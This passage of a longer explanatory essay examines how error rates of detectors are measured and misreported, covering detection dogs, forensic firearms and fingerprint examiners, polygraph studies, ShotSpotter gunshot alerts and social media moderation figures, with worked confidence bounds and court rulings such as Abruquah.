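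The AAFS Standards Board, which writes US forensic standards, based Standard 092 on SWGDOG's guideline for explosives dogs. Karpinsky and colleagues' trial of it included blanks and distracting smells but was only single-blind, and they acknowledge that assessors may have given clues. The ballot draft of the Board's *Standard for Training and Certification of Canine Detection of Illicit Drugs* (2025) still had its approval dates blank.

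The Pacific Northwest Police Detection Dog Association goes further. Fred Helfers, a retired police handler, designed its test so that nobody in the room, including the person running it, knows where the drugs are. He rolls dice to choose the hiding places so that handlers can't guess a pattern. Sometimes the dice leave several searches in a row with no drugs, and some new teams failed when this happened. Helfers thinks they kept searching the car because they expected drugs, and eventually saw an alert that wasn't there.

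How often dogs are retested also varies. Aldo's certificate lasted one year, while New South Wales retests its dogs every three months. NPCA, another American police-dog association, recommends at least 16 hours of training a month to maintain a dog's skills. The value of those hours as evidence also depends on whether the handler knew where the target was. In a 2010 federal case in Kansas, a defence expert criticised a dog's training records because they did not indicate when the handler had known this.

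### How many trials there were

A perfect score in a short test is compatible with a fairly high miss rate. Suppose a detector misses a share m of positives. If the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n of them without a miss is (1 − m)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for m gives the 95% upper bound:

upper bound on the miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a detector misses nothing in 20 trials, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 14%. If the true miss rate were higher, 20 trials without a miss would happen less than one time in twenty. The bound is 4.9% for 60 trials and 1.0% for 300. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answers for all but the smallest tests.

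When there are some misses, the exact binomial method applies the same reasoning. With k misses in n trials, one finds the value of m at which the chance of k or fewer misses is 5%:

sum from i = 0 to k of C(n, i) × m^i × (1 − m)^(n − i) = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials were misses. A spreadsheet can solve this with BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k).

| Positive trials | Bound with no misses | Bound with 1 miss | Bound with 2 misses |
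|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% | 28% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

A dog that finds 18 of 20 targets scores 90%, but its true miss rate could be as high as 28%. NAPWDA allows one miss and sets a pass mark of 91.6%, which would fit a test with 12 targets. If the test does have 12, a team that passes by finding 11 could have a true miss rate as high as 34%.

The same formula works for false alarms if n is the number of blanks. One clean blank search, the minimum for SWGDOG's comprehensive assessment, gives an upper bound of 95% on the false-alarm rate. A team that gave false alerts in 85% of empty rooms, the rate in the church, would pass one blank search about one time in seven.

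A false alert rate also depends on what counts as a trial. Lit and colleagues counted searches of whole rooms, while Karpinsky and colleagues divided false alerts by the number of blank and distracting items. If a row of ten boxes contains two targets, and the dog has an independent 10% chance of alerting falsely to each of the other eight, it will give at least one false alert in 57% of such rows. A false alert rate of 10% per item can therefore mean a much higher rate per car or per room.

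The bounds assume that the trials are independent, and often they aren't. Fifteen runs past the same hidden package are closer to one trial than to fifteen, because whatever makes the package easy to smell is the same each time. A common approximation is:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (g − 1) × r)

Here g is the number of runs per package, and r is the correlation between results on the same package, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same result). For 300 clean trials made up of 20 packages with 15 runs each, if r is 0.5, the effective number of trials is about 38 and the upper bound rises from 1.0% to 7.7%. If r is 1, the effective number is 20 and the bound is 14%. A record with no misses contains no information about r, so the cautious choice is to count packages and ignore the repeats. The same applies to runs by a single dog when the claim is about dogs in general.

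### Whether the test cases resemble real ones

More trials make the estimate more precise, but only for cases like those in the test. The spectrum bias that the FDA warns of in medical studies also affects tests of detection dogs. Suppose a detector finds 98% of easy positives and 50% of hard ones. If 90% of the positives in a test are easy, its recall is 93%. If only 40% are easy in real use, its recall falls to 69%. Both figures are accurate, and adding more easy trials would not reveal the problem, but reporting results separately for easy and hard cases would.

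At the first site in the Standard 092 trials, the researchers sealed ten boxes with packing tape, as someone mailing a bomb would, and filled them with packing material and office supplies. On the first day, only 1 of 20 teams found the box containing one particular explosive. At the second site, the researchers folded the boxes shut without tape or extra packing, and 7 of 10 teams found the same explosive. The teams differed between sites, so the packaging may not account for the whole gap. Still, many handlers at the first site said they did not normally train or certify with closed boxes, and certification with open boxes would not have revealed this difficulty. The problem seems fixable, since 8 of 12 teams found the explosive in taped boxes on the second day.

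Blanks can also be too easy, which makes the false alarm rate look lower than it is. In the more realistic searches, the teams falsely alerted to 14% of the distracting items but only 8% of the plain blanks. Working conditions also affect accuracy. Karpinsky and colleagues cite an experiment in which dogs' accuracy on weak odours fell from about 87% to below 45% after treadmill exercise.

Formal tests are still useful because they can apparently separate good teams from bad ones. The eight teams that found at least 70% of the explosives in the Standard 092 searches averaged 79% in those searches and 86% in the realistic ones, while the weakest group averaged 25% and 29%. But the same researchers set up both kinds of search with the same explosives, so the results are weaker evidence of how the teams would perform on a bomb that someone else had made.

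### When a certificate stops being informative

A certificate applies to the particular detector that was tested, and for dogs that includes the handler. When the dogs in DeChant and colleagues' study missed a target, they had often shown interest in it. The professional teams' dogs sniffed the missed target for about 9.5 seconds longer than a comparable spot nearby, so a more observant handler might have caught some of the misses. *You Are Not My Handler! Impact of Changing Handlers on Dogs’ Behaviours* tested nine dogs with two handlers each. Recall was lower with the second handler, and three of the dogs did not work for that person at all. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason to retest after a change of handler.

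A change in the target is another reason to retest a detector. The review *Canine Olfaction* describes a study in which Lazarowski and Dorman trained dogs to detect potassium chlorate, then tested them on four explosive mixtures that contained it. They found that 87% of the dogs failed to signal at least one mixture. A certificate for detecting the pure chemical would have been correct, but it would have misled anyone relying on the dogs to find bombs.

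There is less evidence about how long a certificate stays informative if neither the team nor the targets change. A one-year term looks more like a convention than a limit based on a measured rate of decline. In the Standard 092 trials, detection of one explosive at the first site rose from 8% on the first day to 50% on the second, while detection of another explosive at the third site fell from 92% to 35%. The searches differed between the two days, so changes in the dogs don't explain all of the difference, but it suggests that a single day's score is a poor guide to the following months. An old certificate followed by regular blind tests is probably better evidence than a recent one with no later tests. Aldo's weekly exercises were not blind, because Wheetley had hidden the drugs himself.

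## Forensic methods in court and the false exclusions nobody checks

A drug dog's alert only has to justify a search, and the search usually gives some idea of whether the dog was right. But when an examiner tells a jury that a bullet came from the defendant's gun, the jury may convict on that opinion, and the trial won't reveal whether it was correct. American judges therefore ask more of forensic evidence than of a dog's alert, including, in principle, an error rate. Most attention has gone to examiners who wrongly link a suspect to a crime. Examiners also wrongly rule out suspects and weapons, and hardly anyone looks for those mistakes.

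An examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with one from a known finger or gun and gives one of three answers. In an identification, the examiner concludes that the marks have the same source. This counts as a flag, so a false identification is a false alarm. In an exclusion (firearms examiners say "elimination"), the examiner concludes that the marks have different sources. The suspect or gun then passes, so a false exclusion is a miss. An answer of "inconclusive" is neither a flag nor a pass, and people disagree about how to count it.

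### What a judge asks before a jury hears an expert

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the conditions for expert testimony in federal courts. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for checking that an expert's method is reliable. Chief Justice Fader (2023), in *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland*, lists the factors that *Daubert* suggested:

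- whether anyone can test the method, and whether anyone has
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and a journal has published it
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether experts in the field generally accept it

No single factor is decisive, and a judge may use some, all or none of them. One factor is an error rate, but the type of error is not specified.

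A December 2023 amendment tightened the wording of Rule 702. The side offering an expert must now show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements, including that the methods are reliable and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the facts of the case. Some judges had previously left doubts about these requirements to the jury. The rule covers an instrument's output when an expert presents it, and a proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to machine output offered without an expert.

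The standard for a search is lower than at trial. Under *Florida v. Harris*, a dog's certification by a genuine organisation can establish probable cause without anyone stating how often the dog is wrong. Investigators may also rely on exploratory methods that would not be good enough for a trial, which can be a sensible way to choose which gun to test first.

### The PCAST report and its critics

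In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) tried to describe the scientific evidence that would satisfy these legal tests, and defined two kinds of validity. A method has "foundational validity" if studies have measured how often it is accurate, how often the same examiner reaches the same answer twice, and how often different examiners agree, and if those rates suit the intended use. It has "validity as applied" in a particular case if the examiner can use the method reliably, did so in that case, and claims no more than the studies support.

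Comparing fingerprints or bullets depends on an examiner's judgment, which nobody can inspect step by step. PCAST therefore called for "black-box" studies, in which researchers give many examiners pairs of samples of known origin and count the wrong answers. It wanted several such studies, run by people with no stake in the result and using samples as difficult as those in real cases.

It also rejected error rates taken from casework. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the FBI had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. That assumes the FBI learned of every mistake. *Up to the Courts*, an article on forensic testimony, describes an even worse example, in which an expert claimed a zero error rate because every defendant in his cases had been convicted.

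When experts report a false identification rate to a jury, PCAST wanted them to give its upper 95% confidence bound, calculated as in the previous section.

Firearms comparison fell short of these standards in 2016, because PCAST found only one properly designed study of it. In four older studies, examiners made 2 false identifications in about 10,200 conclusive answers. Those studies used closed sets, in which every questioned bullet came from one of the guns provided, so an examiner could choose the closest match. The properly designed study, by the US Department of Energy's Ames Laboratory, included bullet casings whose gun was not in the set. Its examiners made 22 false identifications in 1,443 conclusive answers, or 1 in 66, with an upper bound of 1 in 46.

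Prosecutors, examiners and crime laboratory directors criticised the report. In a 2021 statement, the Department of Justice rejected three of its claims: that forensic comparison belongs to metrology (the science of measurement), that a study must meet every one of PCAST's design criteria, and that only black-box studies can establish error rates. The Department relied on the international vocabulary of metrology, in which measurement produces a numerical quantity, whereas examiners compare patterns by eye and report conclusions in words. It added that the Supreme Court allows experts to testify from experience.

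The Department may well be right about the vocabulary, but its argument doesn't remove the need for an error rate. "Same gun" is still true or false even though it is expressed in words, so researchers can count how often it is false. Experience alone can't supply that count if examiners seldom learn which of their answers were wrong. When PCAST asked for well-designed studies it had overlooked, the Department concluded that it had none to add.

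### What the black-box studies found

PCAST's model of a good study was an FBI-sponsored test of fingerprint examiners that Bradford Ulery and three colleagues published in 2011. It involved 169 examiners and 744 pairs of prints. Examiners made false identifications in about 0.1% of comparisons between different people's prints, and false exclusions in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same person. Five examiners made a false identification, while 85% made at least one false exclusion.

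Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89% of their identifications and 90% of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became inconclusive. A study of palm prints found the same imbalance as the 2011 study, with rates of 0.7% for false identifications and 9.5% for false exclusions, according to *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022*. The review adds that examiners in all such studies favour avoiding false identifications at the expense of more false exclusions.

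The Ames Laboratory and the FBI later ran a larger firearms study in response to PCAST (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021, *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1*). By post, 173 volunteer examiners from outside the FBI received packets of 15 sets of bullets and 15 sets of cartridge cases (the metal cases that hold the powder). Each set contained one questioned item and two items fired from a single known gun. In about a third of the sets, the known gun had also fired the questioned item. In the rest, the questioned item came from a different gun of the same make and model. The team that wrote to the examiners did not know the correct answers, and another team scored the responses without knowing who had given them.

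The researchers chose guns and steel ammunition that make comparison difficult. In the round that measured accuracy, the examiners gave these answers:

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, same gun | 1,076 | 288 | 41 |
| Bullets, different guns | 20 | 1,861 | 961 |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 1,056 | 339 | 25 |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 26 | 1,434 | 1,375 |

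Examiners excluded the right gun in 2.9% of the bullet comparisons where it was present, and identified the wrong gun in 0.7% of the others. For cartridge cases, the rates were 1.8% and 0.9%. In the earlier Ames study, false exclusions were less common than false identifications, at 0.4% (4 in 1,090 comparisons) against 1%. Chumbley and colleagues think the later study's steel cartridge cases may explain the increase in false exclusions, since many examiners find that brass takes clearer marks.

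Examiners differed widely. Thirteen made 54 of the 112 errors, while 139 of the 173 made no errors on bullets. But each examiner saw only about eight matching pairs of bullets in this round. If an examiner makes no false exclusions in eight comparisons, their true rate could still be as high as 31%. The study therefore gives a fair estimate of the average for its volunteers, but much less information about the particular examiner who appears in court. Chumbley and colleagues allowed for differences between examiners and put the average false exclusion rate for bullets between 1.9% and 4.3%.

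### How to count "inconclusive"

All these firearms rates treat "inconclusive" as an acceptable answer, although every pair in the study had a correct one. The rates change a great deal under other rules:

| | Inconclusive accepted | Inconclusive left out | Inconclusive counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identifications, bullets | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66% |
| False identifications, cartridge cases | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51% |
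| False exclusions, bullets | 2.9% | 3.7% | 23% |
| False exclusions, cartridge cases | 1.8% | 2.3% | 26% |

PCAST favoured the middle column, because prosecutors normally use only conclusive answers. It imagined a method that gives 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false identifications in 1,000 tests. The first rule gives this method an error rate of 1%, even though all 10 of its conclusive answers are wrong.

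David Faigman, a law school dean who testified for the defence in *Abruquah*, counted inconclusive answers as errors. This gave overall error rates of 53% for bullets and 44% for cartridge cases, which he compared to flipping a coin. The comparison is unfair to the examiners, because when they did identify a gun from a bullet, they were right in 1,076 of 1,096 cases. Chumbley and colleagues point out that guns often don't leave enough marks to support a conclusion, and an examiner who says so has not made a mistake in the ordinary sense.

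An inconclusive answer still has consequences, which depend on who needs the answer. Investigators who want to know how many crime guns an examiner will identify should count it as a miss, which puts recall for bullets at 77%. An innocent gun owner needs an exclusion, but examiners gave one for only 34% of bullets from different guns.

Unclear marks don't seem to explain all the inconclusive answers. Examiners answered "inconclusive" for about 65% of bullets from different guns but only 20% of those from the same gun. Smith and Wells (2024) concluded from a large set of cartridge-case comparisons that some examiners almost certainly knew that the cases did not match but still answered "inconclusive". One participant in the FBI–Ames study reported great reluctance to exclude a gun even when "very confident" that it was the wrong one. Many participants' laboratories do not allow exclusions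 without more information, such as how often the gun was fired between the crime and the test.

An inconclusive answer is therefore evidence against a match. At the study's rates for bullets, it cuts the odds of a match to about a third of what they were. Jurors who hear that an examiner "could not tell" probably don't take it that way.

It is also unclear how well these rates apply to casework. Chumbley and colleagues think real errors may be rarer, because their specimens were unusually hard and they asked examiners not to have colleagues review their answers. Critics reply that volunteers who know they are taking a test behave differently. In 2022 four statisticians listed six problems with firearms studies, including the choice of participants, missing answers and the handling of inconclusive results. *The FBI Laboratory Response to the Declaration Regarding Firearms and Toolmark Error*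 (Smith and Smith, 2022) disputes them. Some evidence supports the critics' view. Research published in 2025 found that examiners say "inconclusive" far more often in studies than at work. If they reach a conclusion on more of the difficult comparisons at work, we can't learn from the studies how often those conclusions are correct.

### Why false exclusions stay hidden

An identification attracts scrutiny. A prosecutor relies on it, a defence lawyer attacks it, and DNA may contradict it years later. By 2016 DNA tests had exonerated 342 convicted people in the United States, and many of their trials had included faulty forensic testimony. But when an examiner excludes a gun, the police return it or put it in storage and look elsewhere. If the exclusion was wrong, there may be no trial, and then reviews that start from convictions won't find the case.

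Laboratories check their work unevenly too. James Hamby, a firearms examiner who testified for the state in *Abruquah*, said laboratories guard against false identifications by having a second examiner review all matches. He did not mention a similar review of exclusions. If exclusions get less review, the result is verification bias.

Hamby also said that in almost 50 years he had never known a second examiner to disagree with the first in real casework. He seemed to regard this as a good sign. But in the FBI–Ames study, two examiners who judged the same bullets separately gave the same answer only 68% of the time for bullets from the same gun and 31% for bullets from different guns, counting the three grades of "inconclusive" as different answers. Reviewers who never disagree are probably not working independently. A blind second examination could help with both kinds of error. In the 2011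 fingerprint study, independent examinations of the same prints caught every false identification and most of the false exclusions.

In *The Neglected Error*, Cuellar (2024) makes the fullest case for testing exclusions. She reviewed 28 validity studies of firearms comparison and found that only about 45% reported error rates for both false identifications and false exclusions. PCAST asked for both rates, but its own summary of the firearms studies gives only the rates of false identifications.

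Her most useful point is about exclusions that look like common sense. Examiners begin with "class characteristics", the features that all guns of a model share, such as the number of grooves in the barrel. If these differ, they exclude the gun without studying the finer marks. But about a third of the exclusions in the FBI–Ames study reportedly cited class differences, although the researchers had compared only guns of the same make and model. In a 2023 proficiency test, 80 examiners attributed an exclusion to class differences, while 56 said that the class characteristics agreed and only the finer marks differed.

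No direct reply to Cuellar seems to have appeared, but existing evidence counters part of her argument. The FBI–Ames study did measure false exclusions, and they were fairly uncommon for difficult pairs. Smith and Wells found that examiners very rarely made false exclusions or false identifications on cartridge cases. In its guidance, the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE) warns against exclusions based on fine marks alone because a gun's marks change with use, and this caution presumably prevents some false exclusions. Cuellar objects that the guidance has no matching warning about identifications, so it works against innocent defendants. Examiners may exclude too readily on class characteristics and too reluctantly on fine marks, so both complaints can be right. Studies have not yet tested how often class-based exclusions are wrong, or how often any exclusion is wrong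 in casework.

The share of exclusions that are wrong could be much higher than the studies suggest, because it depends on which guns the police submit. Suppose they send 1,000 bullets, each for comparison with a gun they already suspect, and 700 of the bullets did come from those guns. At the FBI–Ames rates, examiners would wrongly exclude about 20 of the matching guns and correctly exclude about 101 of the others. About one exclusion in six would be wrong, compared with about 2 of 538 identifications. Examiners who have the actual gun may correctly exclude more of the nonmatching guns, which would lower the share of exclusions that are wrong.

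One reason for the neglect is the legal principle, usually credited to William Blackstone, that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. This is a good reason to worry more about false identifications, but false exclusions can also harm the innocent, because police who wrongly rule out the right gun may turn to someone else's.

Excluding some guns can even incriminate another. If detectives believe that one of three guns fired a bullet, and the examiner excludes two of them, they may conclude that the third fired it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that none of the three fired the bullet, and that each of the three is equally likely to have fired it. Even if both exclusions are certain to be right, the chance that the third gun fired the bullet is only 57%. If the exclusions are only as reliable as those in the FBI–Ames study, and the result for the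 third gun was inconclusive, the chance falls to about 25%. Cuellar recommends that examiners not be told whether there is a closed pool of suspects, and that they warn investigators against reasoning by elimination.

### Rulings since 2023

*Abruquah* is the leading recent decision on firearms evidence. Kobina Abruquah's roommate died of five gunshot wounds in August 2012, and the police found a Glock pistol and a Taurus revolver that Abruquah had hidden. The examiner, Scott McVeigh, excluded the Glock on class characteristics. He then compared the bullets with test shots from the Taurus and told the jury without qualification that the revolver had fired four bullets and a fragment from the scene. The jury convicted Abruquah of murder.

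On 20 June 2023 the Supreme Court of Maryland voted 4–3 to order a new trial. It applied the *Daubert* factors, which Maryland had adopted in 2020, and decided that the studies supported testimony that marks were "consistent or inconsistent" with a particular gun, but not an unqualified statement that the gun had fired the bullets. Several trial judges had already imposed similar limits, but ABA Journal's *Expert can’t offer ‘unqualified opinion’ that crime scene bullets match suspect’s gun* reports that Maryland's was among the first appeals courts to do so. AFTE objected that the majority had overlooked the discipline's foundations, minimised the role of jurors and been vague about what "unqualified" meant.

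Maryland's lower courts have been working out how to apply *Abruquah*. On 20 June 2025 an appeals court found a firearms expert's testimony inadmissible under that ruling and reversed a murder conviction, according to Mealey's *Md. Appeals Court Finds Toolmark Testimony Inadmissible, Reverses Murder Conviction* (2025). Two months later, Mealey's *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (2025) reported a ruling that an examiner could testify that a single unknown gun "could not be excluded" as the source of evidence from two crime scenes. *Abruquah* also does not overturn every older conviction. Mealey's *Maryland Appeals Court Finds Abruquah II Toolmark Ruling Doesn't Mandate New Trial* describes a case in which the court held that the defence had already been on notice that such testimony was in dispute.

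The phrase "could not be excluded" avoids overstatement but leaves out most of what the examiner knows, because it covers both identifications and inconclusive answers. In the FBI–Ames study it would have been true of 97% of bullets from the right gun and 66% of bullets from the wrong one, so hearing it should raise the odds of a match by only about half. An identification raised them roughly a hundredfold. The gap would be smaller if examiners make more false identifications in casework than in the study, and the phrase would be more informative if the alternative were a gun of another model. Even so, jurors could better judge the examiner's actual answer if they heard it with both error rates and their upper bounds, instead of hearing only the cautious phrase.

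## Reading a field record without being misled

The firearms studies leave it unclear how examiners perform in real casework, and records of real cases can only partly answer that question. As with the dogs, a field record can show how many flags a detector raises, their precision if someone follows them up, and how both change over time, but it can't show the detector's recall. Many organisations still publish a percentage from their field records that readers could easily mistake for recall.

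### Polygraph studies that rely on confessions

A polygraph examiner measures physical reactions, such as sweating, while someone answers questions, and uses them to judge whether the person is lying. A guilty suspect who passes the test is a miss. To count misses in real criminal cases, researchers need to know who was guilty, so they commonly use only cases in which the suspect or someone else confessed.

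The National Research Council showed how this can inflate recall. Suppose 300 guilty suspects take a polygraph test, of whom 200 fail and 100 pass. Police and suspects both believe in the polygraph, so 30% of those who fail confess, but only 10% of those who pass do.

| | Failed | Passed | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All guilty suspects | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Guilty suspects who confessed | 60 | 10 | 86% |

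A study of the 70 confessed cases would report a recall of 86%, although the polygraph caught only 67% of the guilty. In general, if true recall is r, and guilty suspects who fail are k times as likely to confess as those who pass:

apparent recall = (k × r) ÷ (k × r + 1 − r)

If k is 3, as in the Council's example, a true recall of 80% looks like 92%. A test that failed half of guilty suspects at random would appear to catch 75% of them. If nobody who passed ever confessed, apparent recall would be 100% however bad the test was.

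We can be fairly sure of the direction of the bias, but not of its size. The Council chose the factor of three for illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the real one. To correct a published figure, we would need to know how many guilty suspects in each group never confessed, and the police don't know that. The field studies the Council reviewed generally didn't report whether a confession came during the test or as a result of failing it.

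Besides the problem with confessions, a failed test can redirect an investigation, so that detectives find evidence against the person who failed and never look for it against someone who passed. Field examiners also usually already know something about the case, and their expectations may affect how they conduct the test. Having a second examiner score the charts blind doesn't remove that influence, because the charts already reflect it.

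The Council suggested that examiners log exactly when each admission occurred and what prompted it. It also suggested that researchers mix the charts of spies caught without the polygraph with those of randomly chosen employees, and have examiners score them blind. But it found no field experiments in the literature. It found only one study of a real screening programme that could be checked against outcomes, and considered that study flawed. An update, *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), concluded that the 2003 findings still stood, although proponents now claimed an accuracy of 90% or more. If that 90% were recall in confessed cases and k were 3, true recall would be 75%.

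### Gunshot detectors and the errors that customers report

ShotSpotter uses microphones to listen for gunfire in roughly 170 cities. Software picks out sounds that may be shots, and employees of the vendor, SoundThinking, review the recordings and decide which to send to police as alerts. The system can miss real gunfire because the microphones don't pick it up or because the software or a reviewer dismisses it.

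The second kind of miss, in which reviewers reject real gunfire, could be common. *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023) reports that over eleven months of 2021, reviewers rejected 648,332 sounds in Chicago that the software had classified as gunfire and approved 43,060. If only 1% of the rejected sounds were gunfire, reviewers would have dismissed about 6,500 real incidents, and recall would have been at most 87%.

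SoundThinking advertises an accuracy of 97% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, and says that an outside firm has verified the accuracy figure. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which SoundThinking commissioned, covers about 672,000 alerts from 2019 to 2021 and gives an accuracy of 97.69%, with false alerts making up 0.36%. These figures count only the errors that police departments reported and that SoundThinking confirmed after investigating. An alert that nobody complains about is counted as correct, and a missed shooting that nobody reports is left out.

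To explain why cities need the system, the audit opens with an estimate that 88% of gunfire incidents go unreported to the police. The estimate also implies that the police could not have told the company about most of the shots the system missed. It comes from research using ShotSpotter's own data, so it depends on the alerts being real. Max makes the same objection, and adds that police departments lack the time and will to report many of the errors they do know about.

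Suppose the system detects 700 of 1,000 shootings and misses 300. If the police hear about 12% of the missed ones, they know of 36, and if they report half of those, the company learns of 18. The company would then calculate an accuracy of 700 out of 718, or 97.5%, for a system with a recall of 70%.

Edgeworth Analytics checked whether departments that seldom report errors were raising the accuracy figure. Removing them lowered it by less than one percentage point, which is reasonable evidence that underreporting by a few departments doesn't explain the result. But the check only compares departments with one another, and none of them can report gunfire that nobody noticed.

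### How a contract can reward false alarms

New York City wrote a similar calculation into its contract. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* gives the formula:

performance = alerts ÷ (alerts + missed incidents + wrongly dismissed incidents)

The score is the number of alerts divided by the sum of alerts and known misses. It differs from recall because it counts every alert as a real shooting, and counts a miss only if a 911 call or a patrol told the police about the shooting. In Manhattan in February 2022, 105 alerts and 30 known misses gave a score of 78%, against a target of 90%. The company could have reached the target without improving detection by sending 165 more false alerts.

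SoundThinking told the auditors that it had moved and replaced sensors in Harlem, and from January to June 2023 every borough scored above 90%. But during those months the police confirmed only 8% to 13% of alerts as shootings, compared with 20% and 17% in the two months of 2022 that the auditors sampled. The season might explain the fall. A fall would also be expected if the company had begun sending more doubtful alerts, though there is no proof that it did. The contract's formula doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

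Those low confirmation rates don't establish the detector's precision either. Of the 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed 122 as shootings and judged 47 unfounded, for example because someone had set off firecrackers. They could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings.

| Treatment of the 771 unconfirmed alerts | Precision |
|---|---|
| All counted as false | 13% |
| Left out | 72% |
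| All counted as real gunfire | 95% |

In *Misinformation in the NYC Comptroller's Report*, SoundThinking objects to treating an unconfirmed alert as a false one, because people who fire guns leave the scene and often pick up the shell casings. The objection is fair, and resembles the argument that a drug dog may have smelled drugs that are no longer there. But it doesn't justify assuming that nearly every unconfirmed alert was gunfire, which a false positive rate of 0.5% requires. The alerts that New York's police positively rejected were alone 5% of that month's total.

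Other records have the same gap. PBS reported that Chicago's inspector general found evidence of a gun-related crime after about 9% of some 50,000 alerts. The Record's *Police records show ShotSpotter is wildly inaccurate in New York City* describes public defenders' analysis of 62,000 alerts over nine years, of which police confirmed 16% as gunfire. These figures are fairly close, but they all leave most alerts unexplained, so their agreement is not much evidence that the remaining alerts were false. "Confirmed" also doesn't always mean that police found evidence, since PBS described all 50,000 Chicago alerts as "confirmed as probable gunshots".

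The New York record is much better evidence about how much officer time the system takes and how quickly officers respond. A city can weigh both without knowing the system's recall. Officers spent about 427 hours in June 2023 on alerts that they could not confirm or that proved unfounded. Officers responding to alerts reached the scene 1 minute 38 seconds faster than those responding to 911 calls about outdoor shots, not 5 minutes faster as public data had suggested.

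### Known shots and known shootings

Live-fire tests avoid the problem of unreported misses, because the testers know when they fired. In a 1996 trial described by the National Institute of Justice (1998), ShotSpotter detected 80% of the shots and located 72%. Max argues that trials this old are weak evidence about the current system, since the equipment has changed and the company's own reviewers took over from local police in 2011. He also criticizes a more recent test by the company, which took place on a quiet autumn night in open car parks and playing fields with an unusually high density of microphones, and did not measure false alarms.

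Max is not a neutral party, since he heads the forensic unit of the public defender's office in Cook County, which includes Chicago, but his criticisms concern facts about the test that anyone can check. He contrasts that test with one of a rival system, SECURES, in two Virginia cities, where testers set off firecrackers as well as guns to measure both kinds of error. The testers also wrote that police dispatch records and officers' reports could help show how useful the system was, but not how accurately it detected real gunshots.

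Another approach is to start from shootings the police already know about and look for matching alerts. Reporters from South Side Weekly and Type Investigations (2024) did this for Chicago, using police data from January 2023 to August 2024. They excluded shootings indoors and inside vehicles, which the system isn't designed to detect. They counted an alert as a match if it came within half a mile and one hour of the shooting, although the contract required locations accurate to 25 metres.

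Even with this generous rule, the system detected only about 78% of known gun crimes and did not reach the required 90% in any month. It detected 70% of homicides and nonfatal shootings. A separate police list showed no alert for 41% of fatal and nonfatal shootings, but that list may include indoor shootings, which would make the system look worse than it is.

SoundThinking replied that the reporters had used selective and misleading data. Some of the missed shootings may have involved silencers or very small calibres, which its Chicago contract excludes, but the reporters note that both are rare in gun crime. The company also pointed out that the Chicago police had never found it in breach of the contract, although the city had a financial reason to do so. This is a weak defence if the police judged it by something like New York's formula. Chicago received more than 70,000 alerts in those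 20 months, and the reporters found roughly 1,200 gun crimes without one. Even if the police had reported all of them, the formula would have given a score of about 98%.

The 78% could itself be too high. If officers find shell casings only because an alert sent them to look, the police data will include the shootings that were detected and leave out similar ones that were missed. This probably matters little when someone is hit. From December 2020 to May 2024, Chicago police helped 498 gunshot victims after an alert, and all but 30 of those cases also had a 911 call. It may matter more when nobody is hit, and the reporters' totals imply a higher detection rate for those shootings, about 83%. The 70% figure therefore seems the better estimate, though it applies only to shootings with victims.

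### What platforms count when they remove posts

Social media companies have published a percentage that is even easier to mistake for recall. In 2021 Facebook, now Meta, said that of the hate speech it removed, it had found more than 97% before any user reported it. The denominator is the hate speech Facebook removed, so posts that stayed up don't affect the figure. If a site has 100,000 hateful posts and removes 5,000 of them, having found 4,850 of those before any user reported them, it can report 97% even though its recall is 5%.

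Facebook's employees had made estimates not far from that. In October 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported from leaked documents that one team estimated that automated systems removed posts responsible for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech on the site. For violence and incitement, the estimate was 0.6%. Facebook answered that the figures covered only automated removals and left out other measures, such as showing a post to fewer people. The estimates are therefore a poor measure of everything the company did about hate speech, but they are much closer than the 97% to the recall of its automated removals.

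Facebook also published a prevalence figure, which it estimated by having reviewers label a sample of what users saw. In the second quarter of 2021, about 5 in every 10,000 views were of hate speech. This figure is more informative than the 97%, because the sample includes posts that the detectors did not flag. But it doesn't measure recall, because prevalence can fall when the detectors improve, when the site shows hateful posts to fewer people, or when users write fewer of them.

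All three figures could be correct. The 97% is a share of removed posts, the 0.05% is a share of all views, and the 3% to 5% is a share of views of hate speech.

### What EU law asks platforms to report

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires providers that use automated moderation to describe its purposes and safeguards and to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language, which matters because a detector that works well in English may do badly in Maltese.

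Article 15 does not specify which error rate to report. A platform could report the share of its automated removals that it reversed on appeal. That rate covers only false alarms, and only those that a user contested and the platform acknowledged. A platform that made appeals harder could lower its reported error rate without making fewer mistakes.

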